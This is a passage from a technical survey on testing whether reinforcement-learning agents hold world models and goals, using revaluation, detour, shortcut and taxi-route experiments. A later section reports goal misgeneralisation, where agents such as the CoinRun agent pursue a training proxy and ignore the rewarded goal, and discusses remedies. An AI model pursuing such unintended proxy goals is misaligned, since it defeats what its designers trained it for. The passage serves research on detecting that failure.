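Sekar and colleagues also trained a Dreamer agent to make the simulated cheetah run forward, then tested whether its model could support running backward or flipping over. The agent did about as badly as random exploration. It may never have experienced the movements it needed, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' agents failed to reach objects they had seen many times. The tester should check the agent's training data to tell these two kinds of failure apart.

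### Preparing for any reward

Plan2Explore has to train a new policy for each reward function. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to avoid this. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the aim of zero-shot reinforcement learning as performing optimally on any reward function given at test time, without further training, planning or fine-tuning.

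Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced a leading method, the forward-backward representation, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*. It learns its own features and a family of policies, each labelled by a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, whereas successor features need a list of features and a set of stored policies.

Let $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a')$ be the expected discounted number of times that an agent will take action $a'$ in state $s'$ if it starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi_z$. Let $\rho(s',a')$ be the share of the training data in which the agent took action $a'$ in state $s'$. The method trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, to satisfy

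$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') = F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The forward network $F$ describes where the agent will go from its current position under policy $\pi_z$, and the backward network $B$ describes each possible destination. During training, the program picks random values of $z$ and updates the predicted visits by temporal-difference learning, without any rewards.

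When the tester supplies a reward function $r$, the agent computes one vector:

$$z_r = \sum_{s',a'} r(s',a')\,B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

The value of an action is the sum of expected visits times rewards, so for the policy with this label it is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^{\pi_{z_r}}(s,a,s',a')\,r(s',a') = F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$$

By definition, the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ picks the action with the largest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, which is the action with the highest value under that policy. A policy that always picks its own highest-value action is optimal. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning only visit predictions for many policies could leave the agent with a search for the best one at test time that takes a lot of computation. Computing the label from the reward removes that search.

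Unlike a basic successor-based agent, an agent with exact $F$ and $B$ would pass the policy revaluation test. In the earlier example, start 1 leads to a choice between X, worth 10, and Y, worth 1, while start 2 leads to Z, worth 12. If $B$ gives each prize its own coordinate, scaled to cancel $\rho$, then $z_r = (10, 1, 12)$. The policy labelled $z_r$ would choose X, so start 1 is worth 10 and the agent prefers start 2, which is worth 12.

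When the reward at Y rises to 20, the label becomes $(10, 20, 12)$. The forward network then predicts a visit to Y after start 1, because the policy would choose Y under the new label. Start 1 is now worth 20, so the agent switches to it.

The agent therefore needs $z_r$ at test time, or enough information to compute it. If the tester names a goal, the agent can use the goal's backward vector as $z_r$. If the tester supplies a reward function, the agent can compute $z_r$ by averaging $r \times B$ over its stored experience. Otherwise it has to explore again and compute the average from the rewards it finds.

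That last option could fail in a LoCA test. The average has to cover the same mix of states as the training data, but the agent sees only the region around T1 during the relearning phase. If it computes $z_r$ from that region alone, the average leaves out T2's reward and the agent keeps going to T1. To pass, it would have to combine the new reward at T1 with its records of rewards elsewhere, which is the same problem that PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed to solve.

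### How well one representation works

Touati and Ollivier tested the method on mazes, the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm. It compared well with methods designed to reach single goals. For more complex rewards, such as reaching one place while avoiding another, they gave examples rather than a quantitative comparison.

Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact representation exists if $d$ is large enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that this requires $d$ to be at least the number of state-action pairs. A maze with 1,000 squares and four actions would therefore need a $d$ of at least 4,000, while Touati and Ollivier used about 100 for navigation. With a smaller $d$, the agent treats any part of the reward uncorrelated with $B$ as 0. Zheng and colleagues show that its value estimates can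 then be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

Touati and Ollivier also proved a limit on the loss from imperfect training. If the predicted visits, divided by $\rho$, are off by at most $\epsilon$ on average and no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{3\,\epsilon\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

This guarantee is weak when the discount factor is high. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best possible return is 100, and the quantities the networks predict also average 100. An average error of 1 per cent then gives $\epsilon = 1$ and a maximum loss of 300, three times the best possible return. The agent may do much better than this, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

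Training can also be unstable, because the policies depend on $F$ and $F$ has to predict where those policies lead. Zheng and colleagues found that the standard convergence argument doesn't apply, and that the method could have difficulty converging even in simple examples. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the expected visits only for the policy that collected the data. In the simple examples, its errors were about 100,000 times smaller. Across 10 simulated control domains, its zero-shot performance was 24 per cent better on average.

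But the simpler method may be worse at policy revaluation. Like a basic successor-based agent, it switches to start 1 when Y rises to 20 only if the data-collecting policy chose Y often enough. An average over many tasks can hide this weakness, so the tester should include a reward that makes a rarely chosen option best.

Other recent work tries to improve the data and the networks. The 2025 survey reports that earlier versions did worse when trained on small datasets with little variety. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) directs exploration towards places where the predicted visits are uncertain, and reports that the agent then needs less experience. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better zero-shot performance from more expressive networks for $F$ and $B$. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning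 with General Utilities* (2026) notes that the original method may not find the best policy when that policy chooses actions at random.

### Replay in a network of oscillators

In *Phasor Agents*, Trappe (2026) ran a much smaller test that is closer to the rat experiments. The agent stores what it learns in the connections between simulated oscillators. It explored a grid for 80 episodes with no goal, although it received curiosity rewards and a small penalty for each step. Trappe then added a goal and measured success before any rewarded trial.

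| Agent | Success at the start of the rewarded phase |
|---|---|
| Exploration without offline replay | 6.5% |
| Exploration with offline replay | 39.4% |
| The same, with the stored phase patterns scrambled | 3.9% |
| Dyna-Q, which replays exact records of past steps | 65.8% |

Replay made a large difference, and the scrambled condition suggests that the agent needed its stored patterns to be intact, not just extra computing time. But none of the eight conditions included an agent that had never explored, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much exploration contributed. The preprint tests only small grids that the agent can see in full, and ordinary table-based Dyna-Q did considerably better.

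### Unrewarded training in language models

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models. The models wrote several answers to each training question. In ordinary reward training, an answer becomes more likely if it scores above the average for that question. In the unrewarded phase, the experimenters gave every answer a weight of 1, right or wrong. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

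| Model | Before training | After the unrewarded phase | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

The advantage of starting without reward is small, and the scores compared are each model's best average, which favours lucky results. Two of the tests are also very short, and Qwen 1.5B's advantage of 3.1 points comes mostly from five extra correct answers on them. Judging by the settings, each phase appears to have run for 500 steps. If so, the two-phase models also trained for twice as long.

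The first phase probably wasn't free of reward, either. The training formula divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. For newly sampled answers, ignoring the penalty for drifting from the original model, this has the same average effect as giving an answer of $L$ tokens a reward of $1/L$. An answer of 100 tokens would get 0.01 and one of 1,000 tokens only 0.001, so the training favours short answers. This might help a model that rambles or runs out of space, without teaching it any mathematics.

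Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that performance should improve, but it assumes something close to its conclusion, namely that the better an answer is, the more its probability has already risen relative to the original model. The design also lacks the central feature of a latent learning test, which is exploration of an environment whose layout later becomes useful. A closer test would be to let a language-model agent explore a set of files or web pages without a task, then ask it to find something it had come across and compare its performance with that of an agent that had explored a different set.

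## Detour and shortcut tests: when the routes change

Detour tests close a route to a reward that stays in place, whereas latent learning tests add a reward to an unchanged layout. Carvalho and colleagues explain that a closed route is hard for an agent that relies on stored values, because each value sums up a whole route and one blocked passage makes many of them wrong at once. In an agent's model of the environment, the same blockage changes only one place.

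### A small maze

Suppose a lobby has three doors, each opening onto a path to food. The short path takes 6 steps, the medium path 10 and the long path 16. The short and medium paths meet at a junction and share the last two steps, much as in Tolman and Honzik's maze for rats. The tester then blocks the passage just beyond the junction, so that only the long path still leads to the food.

The block removes one connection but changes the distance to the food from 16 of the maze's 28 other squares. Four of these are at the start of the long path, where the quickest route to the food used to go back through the lobby.

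The agent needs enough experience of all three paths before the test. A trained agent would almost always choose the short one, so the tester should force some trips along the other two. Otherwise a failure may only mean that the agent never learned the long path.

The agent must then learn about the block without making a new choice in the lobby. The tester can start each relearning episode at the junction and end it after three steps, so the agent cannot reach the lobby, which is four steps away. The block should also be out of sight from the lobby. The tester then freezes learning, returns the agent to the lobby and records which door it takes.

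An agent can take the long path without using any knowledge of the maze. For example, an agent that keeps to the left-hand wall passes whenever the long path is behind the leftmost door. The tester should therefore train some agents in a mirror image of the maze and test each agent in three conditions:

| Condition | Best door |
|---|---|
| No block | Short |
| Block on the short path, before the junction | Medium |
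| Block beyond the junction | Long |

An agent that always takes the same door gets one of the three conditions right, and an agent that responds to any block by taking its second-favourite path gets two. An agent that chooses at random gets all three right once in 27 attempts on average.

### Scoring the route

The agent's first choice in the lobby is the clearest measure. Other useful measures from the rest of the trip include how much longer the path is than the shortest one still open and how often the agent walks up to the block. The table shows four ways of behaving when the block is beyond the junction, for agents that retrace their steps after reaching the block.

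| Behaviour | First door | Steps to the food | Steps divided by the shortest route | Visits to the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the block into account | Long | 16 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Avoids only the short path | Medium | 32 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Tries the paths in order of past preference | Short | 40 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Follows the left wall, with the long door leftmost | Long | 16 | 1.0 | 0 |

The wall follower scores perfectly here, and only the other conditions show that it is just following walls. The two agents that reach the block also need to remember, within the trip, which paths have failed. An agent with frozen weights and no memory may keep returning to the block until time runs out. The tester should count such trips as failures, because excluding them would make the average path look too short.

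In many experiments the agent discovers the block by running into it. Even a perfect planner would then walk 4 steps to the junction, 4 back and 16 to the food. Dividing these 24 steps by the 16 steps of the detour gives a ratio of 1.5, although the planner made no mistake. The right comparison is with the best route for an agent that doesn't yet know about the block, which is 24 steps.

### Rats, people and agents on the same layouts

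de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, tested nine rats, 18 people and three kinds of simulated agent on the same sequence of changing mazes. The rats moved on a platform of 100 removable tiles in a 10-by-10 grid. People explored a virtual version, with fog that hid everything except neighbouring tiles and a distant landmark. The goal was unmarked and stayed in the same place.

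After training subjects on the complete platform, the experimenters removed tiles to block direct routes. They used 25 layouts, with ten trials of up to 45 seconds on each.

The three agents started with the best policy for the complete platform. One was a model-free Q-learner and one used the SR. The third, a planner, kept a record of which tiles were present, corrected the record as it passed them, and searched for the shortest route. None used replay.

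The experimenters made each agent follow paths the rats and people had taken, and calculated how likely each next step was given the agent's values. The SR agent gave the best fit in 70 per cent of human trials and 60 per cent of rat trials. The model-free agent fitted worst for both species.

However, the planner reached the goal most often, and its success rate was the closest to people's. From success rates alone, a tester would have concluded that people were planning. De Cothi and colleagues could draw a different conclusion because they also examined the routes.

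The researchers then let the agents choose their own routes and measured how close these came to the routes people and rats took. People's routes were closer to the planner's in the first five trials on each layout and closer to the SR agent's in the last five. The rats' routes were closest to the SR agent's overall.

People may plan when a layout is new and later rely on stored predictions, which take less effort. But the starting positions also became harder over the ten trials, so the change may reflect longer routes instead of greater familiarity. The planner also searched the whole maze perfectly. Someone who planned only a few steps ahead or used replay might look more like an SR agent.

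These results don't contradict the prediction that a basic SR agent fails immediately after a route changes, because the agents here discovered missing tiles as they moved and could update their predictions over ten trials. The experiment shows which learning method best matched the animals' routes, but not whether the animals could use what they had learned elsewhere about a block.

The order of the layouts also mattered. The agents reached the goal more often when the best routes resembled those in the previous layout than when they conflicted with them. Before using a new layout, a tester should check that the old policy does badly in it.

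### Deep agents and newly opened doors

A shortcut test opens a route instead of closing one. The best-known result for a deep agent comes from Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. They trained a network on simulated rat movements, and some of its units came to behave like grid cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations. They built this network into an agent that learned by reinforcement to reach goals in virtual mazes.

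DeepMind (2018), where the research took place, reports that an agent with grid-like units took new routes and shortcuts when they became available. A commentary on Portside describes a comparison agent that used signals for place and head direction instead. Both agents took similar paths while learning, but only the one with grid-like units found the shorter routes when closed doors opened.

In Nautilus' *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, Banino interprets the result as vector-based navigation, in which the agent uses the goal's position to find a more direct route. The result doesn't show that the agent knew how the corridors connected, because an agent can pass a shortcut test by simply heading for the goal. Such an agent can still fail a detour test, since a detour often starts by leading away from the goal.

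A tester could check for this by also opening a door that faces the goal but leads to a dead end. The agent would first explore the dead end from inside, without passing through the door. An agent that knows the layout should ignore this door, while one that follows the goal's direction, or is attracted to anything new, should take it.

According to de Cothi and colleagues, earlier studies found that rats often need several exposures to a set of paths before they switch to the best shortcut, and that people can be poor at judging directions in walled mazes.

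### Does the agent use a map at all?

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, asked whether a typical deep navigation agent of the time used a map at all. Their recurrent agent saw a maze from a first-person view and returned to a starting point every time it reached the goal. If it remembered the layout, it should have found the goal faster after the first visit. They measured this with a ratio:

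$$\text{latency ratio} = \frac{\tau_1}{(\tau_N-\tau_1)/(N-1)}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the step on which the agent first reaches the goal, and $\tau_N$ is the step on which it reaches the goal for the $N$th time. An agent that arrives at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 takes 300 steps to find the goal and 100 steps for each return, so its ratio is $300/100 = 3$. A ratio near 1 means that finding the goal once did not help the agent return. Another measure is the distance the agent travelled on later trips divided by an estimate of the shortest distance.

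| Training and test | Latency ratio | Later routes |
|---|---|---|
| Same maze, same goal | Near 1, as expected, because the agent already knows the goal | Close to the shortest |
| Same maze, goal moves between episodes | Above 1 on average | Longer than necessary |
| Trained on 1,000 mazes, tested on ten of them with changing goals | Near 1 | Much longer than necessary |

Dhiman and colleagues tested the agent on 100 mazes it had never seen and found no evidence that it gathered or used map information. The near-perfect routes in the first row don't require a map, because the agent could have learned which way to turn at each point. The researchers closed no routes, so they didn't test detours directly, but an agent that can't find its way back to a goal it has just visited is unlikely to plan a way around a blocked route.

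A more recent experiment includes a detour test but uses a much simpler agent, the oscillator network from the latent learning tests. Trappe reports that this network also had an advantage on detours after exploring without a goal.

### A slippery region is not a detour

The slippery version of LoCA does not test whether an agent adapts to changed routes, because T2 is the best choice from elsewhere with or without the slipping.

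Slipping barely changes the value of a trip to T1. Suppose a slip has a probability of 0.2 and wastes one step, the region around T1 is three squares deep, and the discount factor is 0.97. Slipping then lowers the value of entering the region by about 2 per cent, while the fall in reward lowers it by 75 per cent.

The partial-model agent that retrained only its reward prediction for T1 couldn't have updated its predictions of movement. Alver and colleagues still report much the same pattern of results as in ordinary LoCA.

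A real detour version would keep the rewards at 4 and 2 and put a wall around T1. During relearning, the agent would find that it could no longer reach T1, so it would have no reason to lower its estimate of the reward there. To choose T2 from elsewhere, it would have to use what it had learned about the wall.

### Taxi directions and forced turns

Ordinary performance can be a misleading test of a model's internal map, and the clearest example comes from sequence models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, the models predicted the route one turn at a time. One model learned from shortest routes and produced the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. Another learned from random walks through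 the streets.

The experimenters then sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable. The table shows the percentage of trips with a valid route for each probability of a forced turn at each step.

| Training data | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

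The shortest-route model's success rate fell from 99 to 69 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being forced. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, and about 68 per cent of trips of that length would have no forced turn. This is almost the same as the success rate, which suggests that the model rarely recovered from even one forced turn.

A model can predict legal turns almost perfectly and still represent little of the layout. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, most moves are legal, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the discs, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

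The experimenters therefore also compared different routes to the same intersection. A model with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes to the destination whichever way the taxi arrived. A perfect map scores 1 on this measure. The random-walk model scored 0.50 and the shortest-route model 0.10.

Forced turns differ from a detour test because no street closed and the models had no way to learn of a closure. The experiment tested whether a model could continue from a place its usual route would not have reached, which is necessary for taking a detour but not sufficient. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses the taxi data because it reveals impossible routes that tests of the next step can miss.

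### A good map and a lost position

A failed detour can be as misleading as a successful ordinary trip, because a model may fail despite having an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found such a map in the random-walk model's internal activity. From this activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they edited the activity to represent a different intersection, the model usually chose a turn that suited the new location, so it was using this information.

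The model's errors came largely from poor tracking of its location. Its signal for the current intersection weakened when a trip had already taken many turns and the destination was still far away. Signals for other intersections could then interfere and cause the model to output a turn that didn't exist at its true location. Forced turns made this more likely because they kept sending the taxi away from its destination.

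In their hardest detour test, the experimenters forced the least likely legal turn 75 per cent of the time. The random-walk model succeeded on 63.1 per cent of trips, and on 71.9 per cent when they strengthened the signal for the correct position. This removed only about a quarter of the failures, so the model losing track of its position may not explain all of them.

The shortest-route model succeeded on none of the trips with detours, and the experimenters could reliably identify the current intersection for only 12.7 per cent of intersections. Both models gave excellent directions on ordinary trips, but the shortest-route model had not learned a good map, while the other model had.

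A tester can look for this difference by running the detour test twice, once normally and once while strengthening the agent's internal signal for its true location. If the agent passes only with the strengthened signal, it has a usable map but loses track of where it is.

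## What a pass or a failure says about goals

A rat that presses a lever less after it has come to dislike the food seems to have been pressing to get the food. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate the standard they proposed in 1990 for drawing that conclusion. Under this standard, an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it results from a belief that the action brings about an outcome, together with a desire for that outcome.

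Psychologists have defined goal-directed action by similar pairs of requirements. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action is goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in both its causal link with its consequences and the value of those consequences. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* also requires the agent to select its actions using an internal representation of the outcome it wants.

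### Testing the desire and the belief

Devaluation tests the desire because it changes what the food is worth without changing what pressing does.

Reward revaluation is a weaker test of whether a rat believes that pressing a lever produces food. The rat may approach the lever just because it has often seen the lever shortly before eating. Once the food disgusts the rat, it would approach the lever less and therefore press it less, even if it had no belief about what pressing does.

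Contingency degradation tests the belief by weakening the link between action and outcome while the outcome keeps its worth. A simple measure of the link is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

Suppose a rat gets a pellet for half of its presses and none without pressing, so $\Delta P$ is 0.5. The tester then starts giving free pellets half of the time when the rat isn't pressing. $\Delta P$ falls to 0, although the pellets taste the same and still follow half of the presses. A rat that presses because it believes pressing gets it food should now press less. *The three principles of action* describes a harsher version in which pressing stops the food, so $\Delta P$ becomes negative.

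Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that fails this harsher test. It had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and it pecked at the stimulus. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out because the stimulus no longer signalled food. Once the pigeon stopped, food followed the stimulus again, so the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

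Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal might keep responding because it still gets food often enough to believe that responding works. But a pigeon that got food by not pecking later started pecking again, which counts against this explanation.

The usual form of contingency degradation is too easy for an artificial agent. If a Q-learner receives the free food while it is choosing between pressing and waiting, it gradually raises its value for waiting and presses less. The tester therefore has to reveal the change while the agent is not making that choice, as in a devaluation test.

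Suppose the left door of the lobby costs 1 point to open, so turning left is worth $9 - 1 = 8$ and turning right is worth 3.6. The tester replaces prize B with a second copy of prize A, still worth 10, so the agent can now get prize A without opening the left door. Every relearning episode starts in one of the halls. A planner now values the right door at 9 and switches. A Q-learner keeps its old values and goes left. A basic successor-based agent also goes left, because it still predicts that the right door leads to prize B. This agent passes the test of desire, but it fails the test of belief, at least until it has made new trips from the lobby.

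Heyes and Dickinson add that evolution makes much of an animal's behaviour look rational in its normal surroundings, whatever mechanism produces it, so testers have to change those surroundings. The same applies to an agent's training environment.

### Passes and failures that mislead

There is some evidence that performance on devaluation tests and planning are correlated in people. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015), 90 people played two versions of the two-step task, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the experimenters told the players that their container for one kind of coin was full, which made further coins of that kind worthless. The players then made 20 more choices without seeing the results. To check whether the players understood which kind was worthless, the experimenters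 also let them collect coins freely for four seconds.

The experimenters measured planning by the interaction between reward and transition. Its coefficient was 0.08 for a player of average sensitivity to devaluation and rose by 0.10 with each standard deviation of sensitivity. A player one standard deviation above average would have a coefficient of 0.18, and a player one standard deviation below would have $-0.02$, which is no sign of planning. The measure of model-free learning did not predict sensitivity. But these are correlations between two kinds of behaviour, and Akam and colleagues showed that agents can produce the interaction without planning.

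For artificial agents, the inference from behaviour to goals can fail in both directions:

| Result | How it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The network treats two places alike | The left door loses value because it has the same wallpaper as hall A |
| Pass | The agent corrected a stored value before the test | A model-free agent replays old steps between relearning and the test |
| Pass | Training taught a response for each case | A two-step agent learns "after a prize in hall B, go right" |
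| Fail | The agent's forecast leaves out the new best choice | A successor-based agent knows that Y pays 20 but doesn't expect to visit it |
| Fail | The agent has a correct model but doesn't apply it far enough away | A grid planner updates only the square it is standing on |
| Fail | The agent can't retrieve what it knows | A transformer recites symbol pairs that it can't use to encode a message |
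| Fail | The agent represents the outcome with an outdated worth | DreamerV2 trains on old rewards for T1 |
| Fail | News of the change can't reach the agent | A frozen policy has no memory and sees the same lobby as before |

The replaying agent is a borderline case. Its records connect the left door with the prize, so information about the outcome shaped its choice. But when it chooses, it uses only a number learned beforehand. If the prize changes again and the tester leaves no time for replay, its choice won't reflect the change.

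An agent can fail for at least three reasons. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains that goal-directed action can break down at knowing what an action causes, at valuing the outcome, or at combining the two. A tester can examine the first two separately by checking what the agent predicts will happen if it turns left and what reward it predicts at the prize. If both predictions are correct and the agent still turns left, it has failed to combine them.

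The tester may also have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of testing thirsty rats that have never tried the food or drink while thirsty. They therefore accept that no single test is decisive, but insist that some results must be able to count against an intentional explanation. Otherwise, such an explanation would also apply to sunflowers turning toward the light.

### Whether a successor-based agent has a goal

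A successor-based agent in the lobby has one number for how much turning left leads to prize A and another for what the prize is worth. Changing either number shifts the agent's choice in the appropriate direction. Together they resemble a belief joined to a desire, even though the agent doesn't search through possible futures.

However, as in the junction example, the agent can learn that Y gives a reward of 20 and still choose the other start, because its forecast is based on its old policy. An agent that wanted Y and knew how to reach it would go there, but this agent's correct value for Y doesn't influence its choice between the two starts.

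We can reasonably say that such an agent has goals for the outcomes its usual policy reaches, but only a reward number for other outcomes. Some people may prefer to use the word "goal" only for agents that can find new ways to reach an outcome.

### Reward, prediction and outcome

Reward revaluation makes it easy to confuse three things. The reward signal is the number the environment sends to the training program. The prediction is the agent's estimate of future reward. The outcome sought is the event that the agent's choices tend to bring about when circumstances change.

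Suppose the agent still turns left after learning that prize A has lost its reward. It may be acting out of habit, or it may seek prize A itself, whatever reward comes with it. The tester can distinguish these explanations with a second test in which the prizes swap places but keep their original rewards. The agent again learns about the change only in the halls.

| What controls the choice | Prize A loses its reward | Prize A moves behind the right door |
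|---|---|---|
| A habit of turning left | Left | Left |
| Seeking prize A | Left | Right |
| Seeking the highest predicted reward | Right | Right |

An agent that fails a devaluation test may therefore have a goal that the tester didn't change.

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that a trained agent may pursue things that accompanied reward in training rather than reward itself. In reinforcement learning, the training program uses reward to adjust the agent, strengthening the computations that led to the reward. Those computations may represent prizes or places but not reward.

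One reply is that some agents are built around a reward prediction. A commenter on the online post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* notes that model-based agents typically search for actions that achieve high reward. PlaNet works this way, but it chooses actions by predicted reward rather than the actual reward signal, so an outdated prediction can mislead it.

Another reply is that training can still favour agents that pursue reward. Whenever reward and the things that usually accompany it occur separately during training, an agent that pursues reward gets more of it than one that pursues those other things. The strength of this reply depends on how often that happens.

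### When the outcome has companions

Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, in which the agent starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin also meant reaching the end. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

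The source of this agent's reward, the place where it predicted the most reward and the place it ended up were all different. The reward came from the coin. The critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, gave high values to the end of the level, and across 950 images its values did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept running right and went through it in all 114 cases.

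A devaluation test alone would reveal little about this agent. If the tester made the coin worthless but left it in its usual place, and the agent stopped going there, either the coin or the end of the level might have lost its value for the agent. If the agent kept going, it might be acting from habit or seeking the right-hand end. To distinguish these explanations, the tester has to move the coin, the wall and the end of the level separately.

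The problem can be hard to see from success rates alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, slightly more often than a baseline that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps, which got it in 55.50 per cent. Without that baseline, the agent's result could look like partial success.

Two features of a goal's appearance can also occur together throughout training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. During training, the agent had never needed to distinguish a goal of reaching yellow things from a goal of reaching lines.

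Separating the coin from the end of the level during training helps agents learn to pursue the coin. When coins were placed randomly in only 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels, agents pursued them much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

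Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to stop an agent from learning to pursue the companion instead of the true goal. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the companion perfectly and still fall clearly short of the best return on the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent's average return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\epsilon$, training can end with an agent that pursues the companion. For example, if 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, ignoring the true goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

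In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. Under ordinary training, it kept going to the corner until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually with a dish instead, separating the two in about 1 per cent of levels was enough for the mouse to pursue the cheese. The share of such levels an agent needs evidently depends on what usually accompanies the cheese.

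Their remedy is to train the agent more often on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible return, a shortfall called regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, these are levels with the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods they tried worked in the corner task when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. But the remedy depends on estimating the best return well. In a harder task with keys and chests, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from experience. A tester can likewise search for levels where a trained agent does unexpectedly badly, since these may reveal a companion that nobody thought to move.

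### What competence over many goals implies

If an agent can pursue many different goals on request, its behaviour reveals more about what it knows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such an agent must have learned a model of its environment. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay fixed, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it sees the current state in full.
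- The agent takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "reach hall A, then open the box", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can then estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. For $n > 1$, the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

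$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P = 0.5$ and the agent is perfect at goals with 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to about 0.14. With two subgoals, even a perfect agent gives a limit of 0.71, which is almost useless.

The proof uses either-or goals. In a simplified case, the left door leads to hall A 70 per cent of the time. The agent will go through it ten times and must first commit to reaching hall A either more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times. "More than 6" succeeds 65 per cent of the time, but "more than 7" only 38 per cent. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than $k$" at $k=6$ and "at most $k$" at $k=7$, and the outsider can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7.

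Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the transitions with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about competence.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent trained on one goal, because an outsider can't query it with other goals. If the agent always turns left for prize A, that choice is consistent with many layouts. Turning left is worth 9 if the door always leads to hall A and 5.4 if it does so 60 per cent of the time and otherwise leads nowhere. Both values exceed 3.6, so the agent turns left in either case. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

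The theorem shows that an outsider can extract a model from an agent's policy, but it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. It also takes the goals as given, so it can't show what an agent seeks when nobody has given it a goal.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an imperfect general agent can't satisfy the assumption of competence at every goal, because some composite goal will have no useful guarantee. The paper instead certifies the agent's world model one transition at a time, using only goals that involve that transition. This suits revaluation tests better, since a tester usually needs to know whether the agent has learned one particular link.

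### Goals without a model

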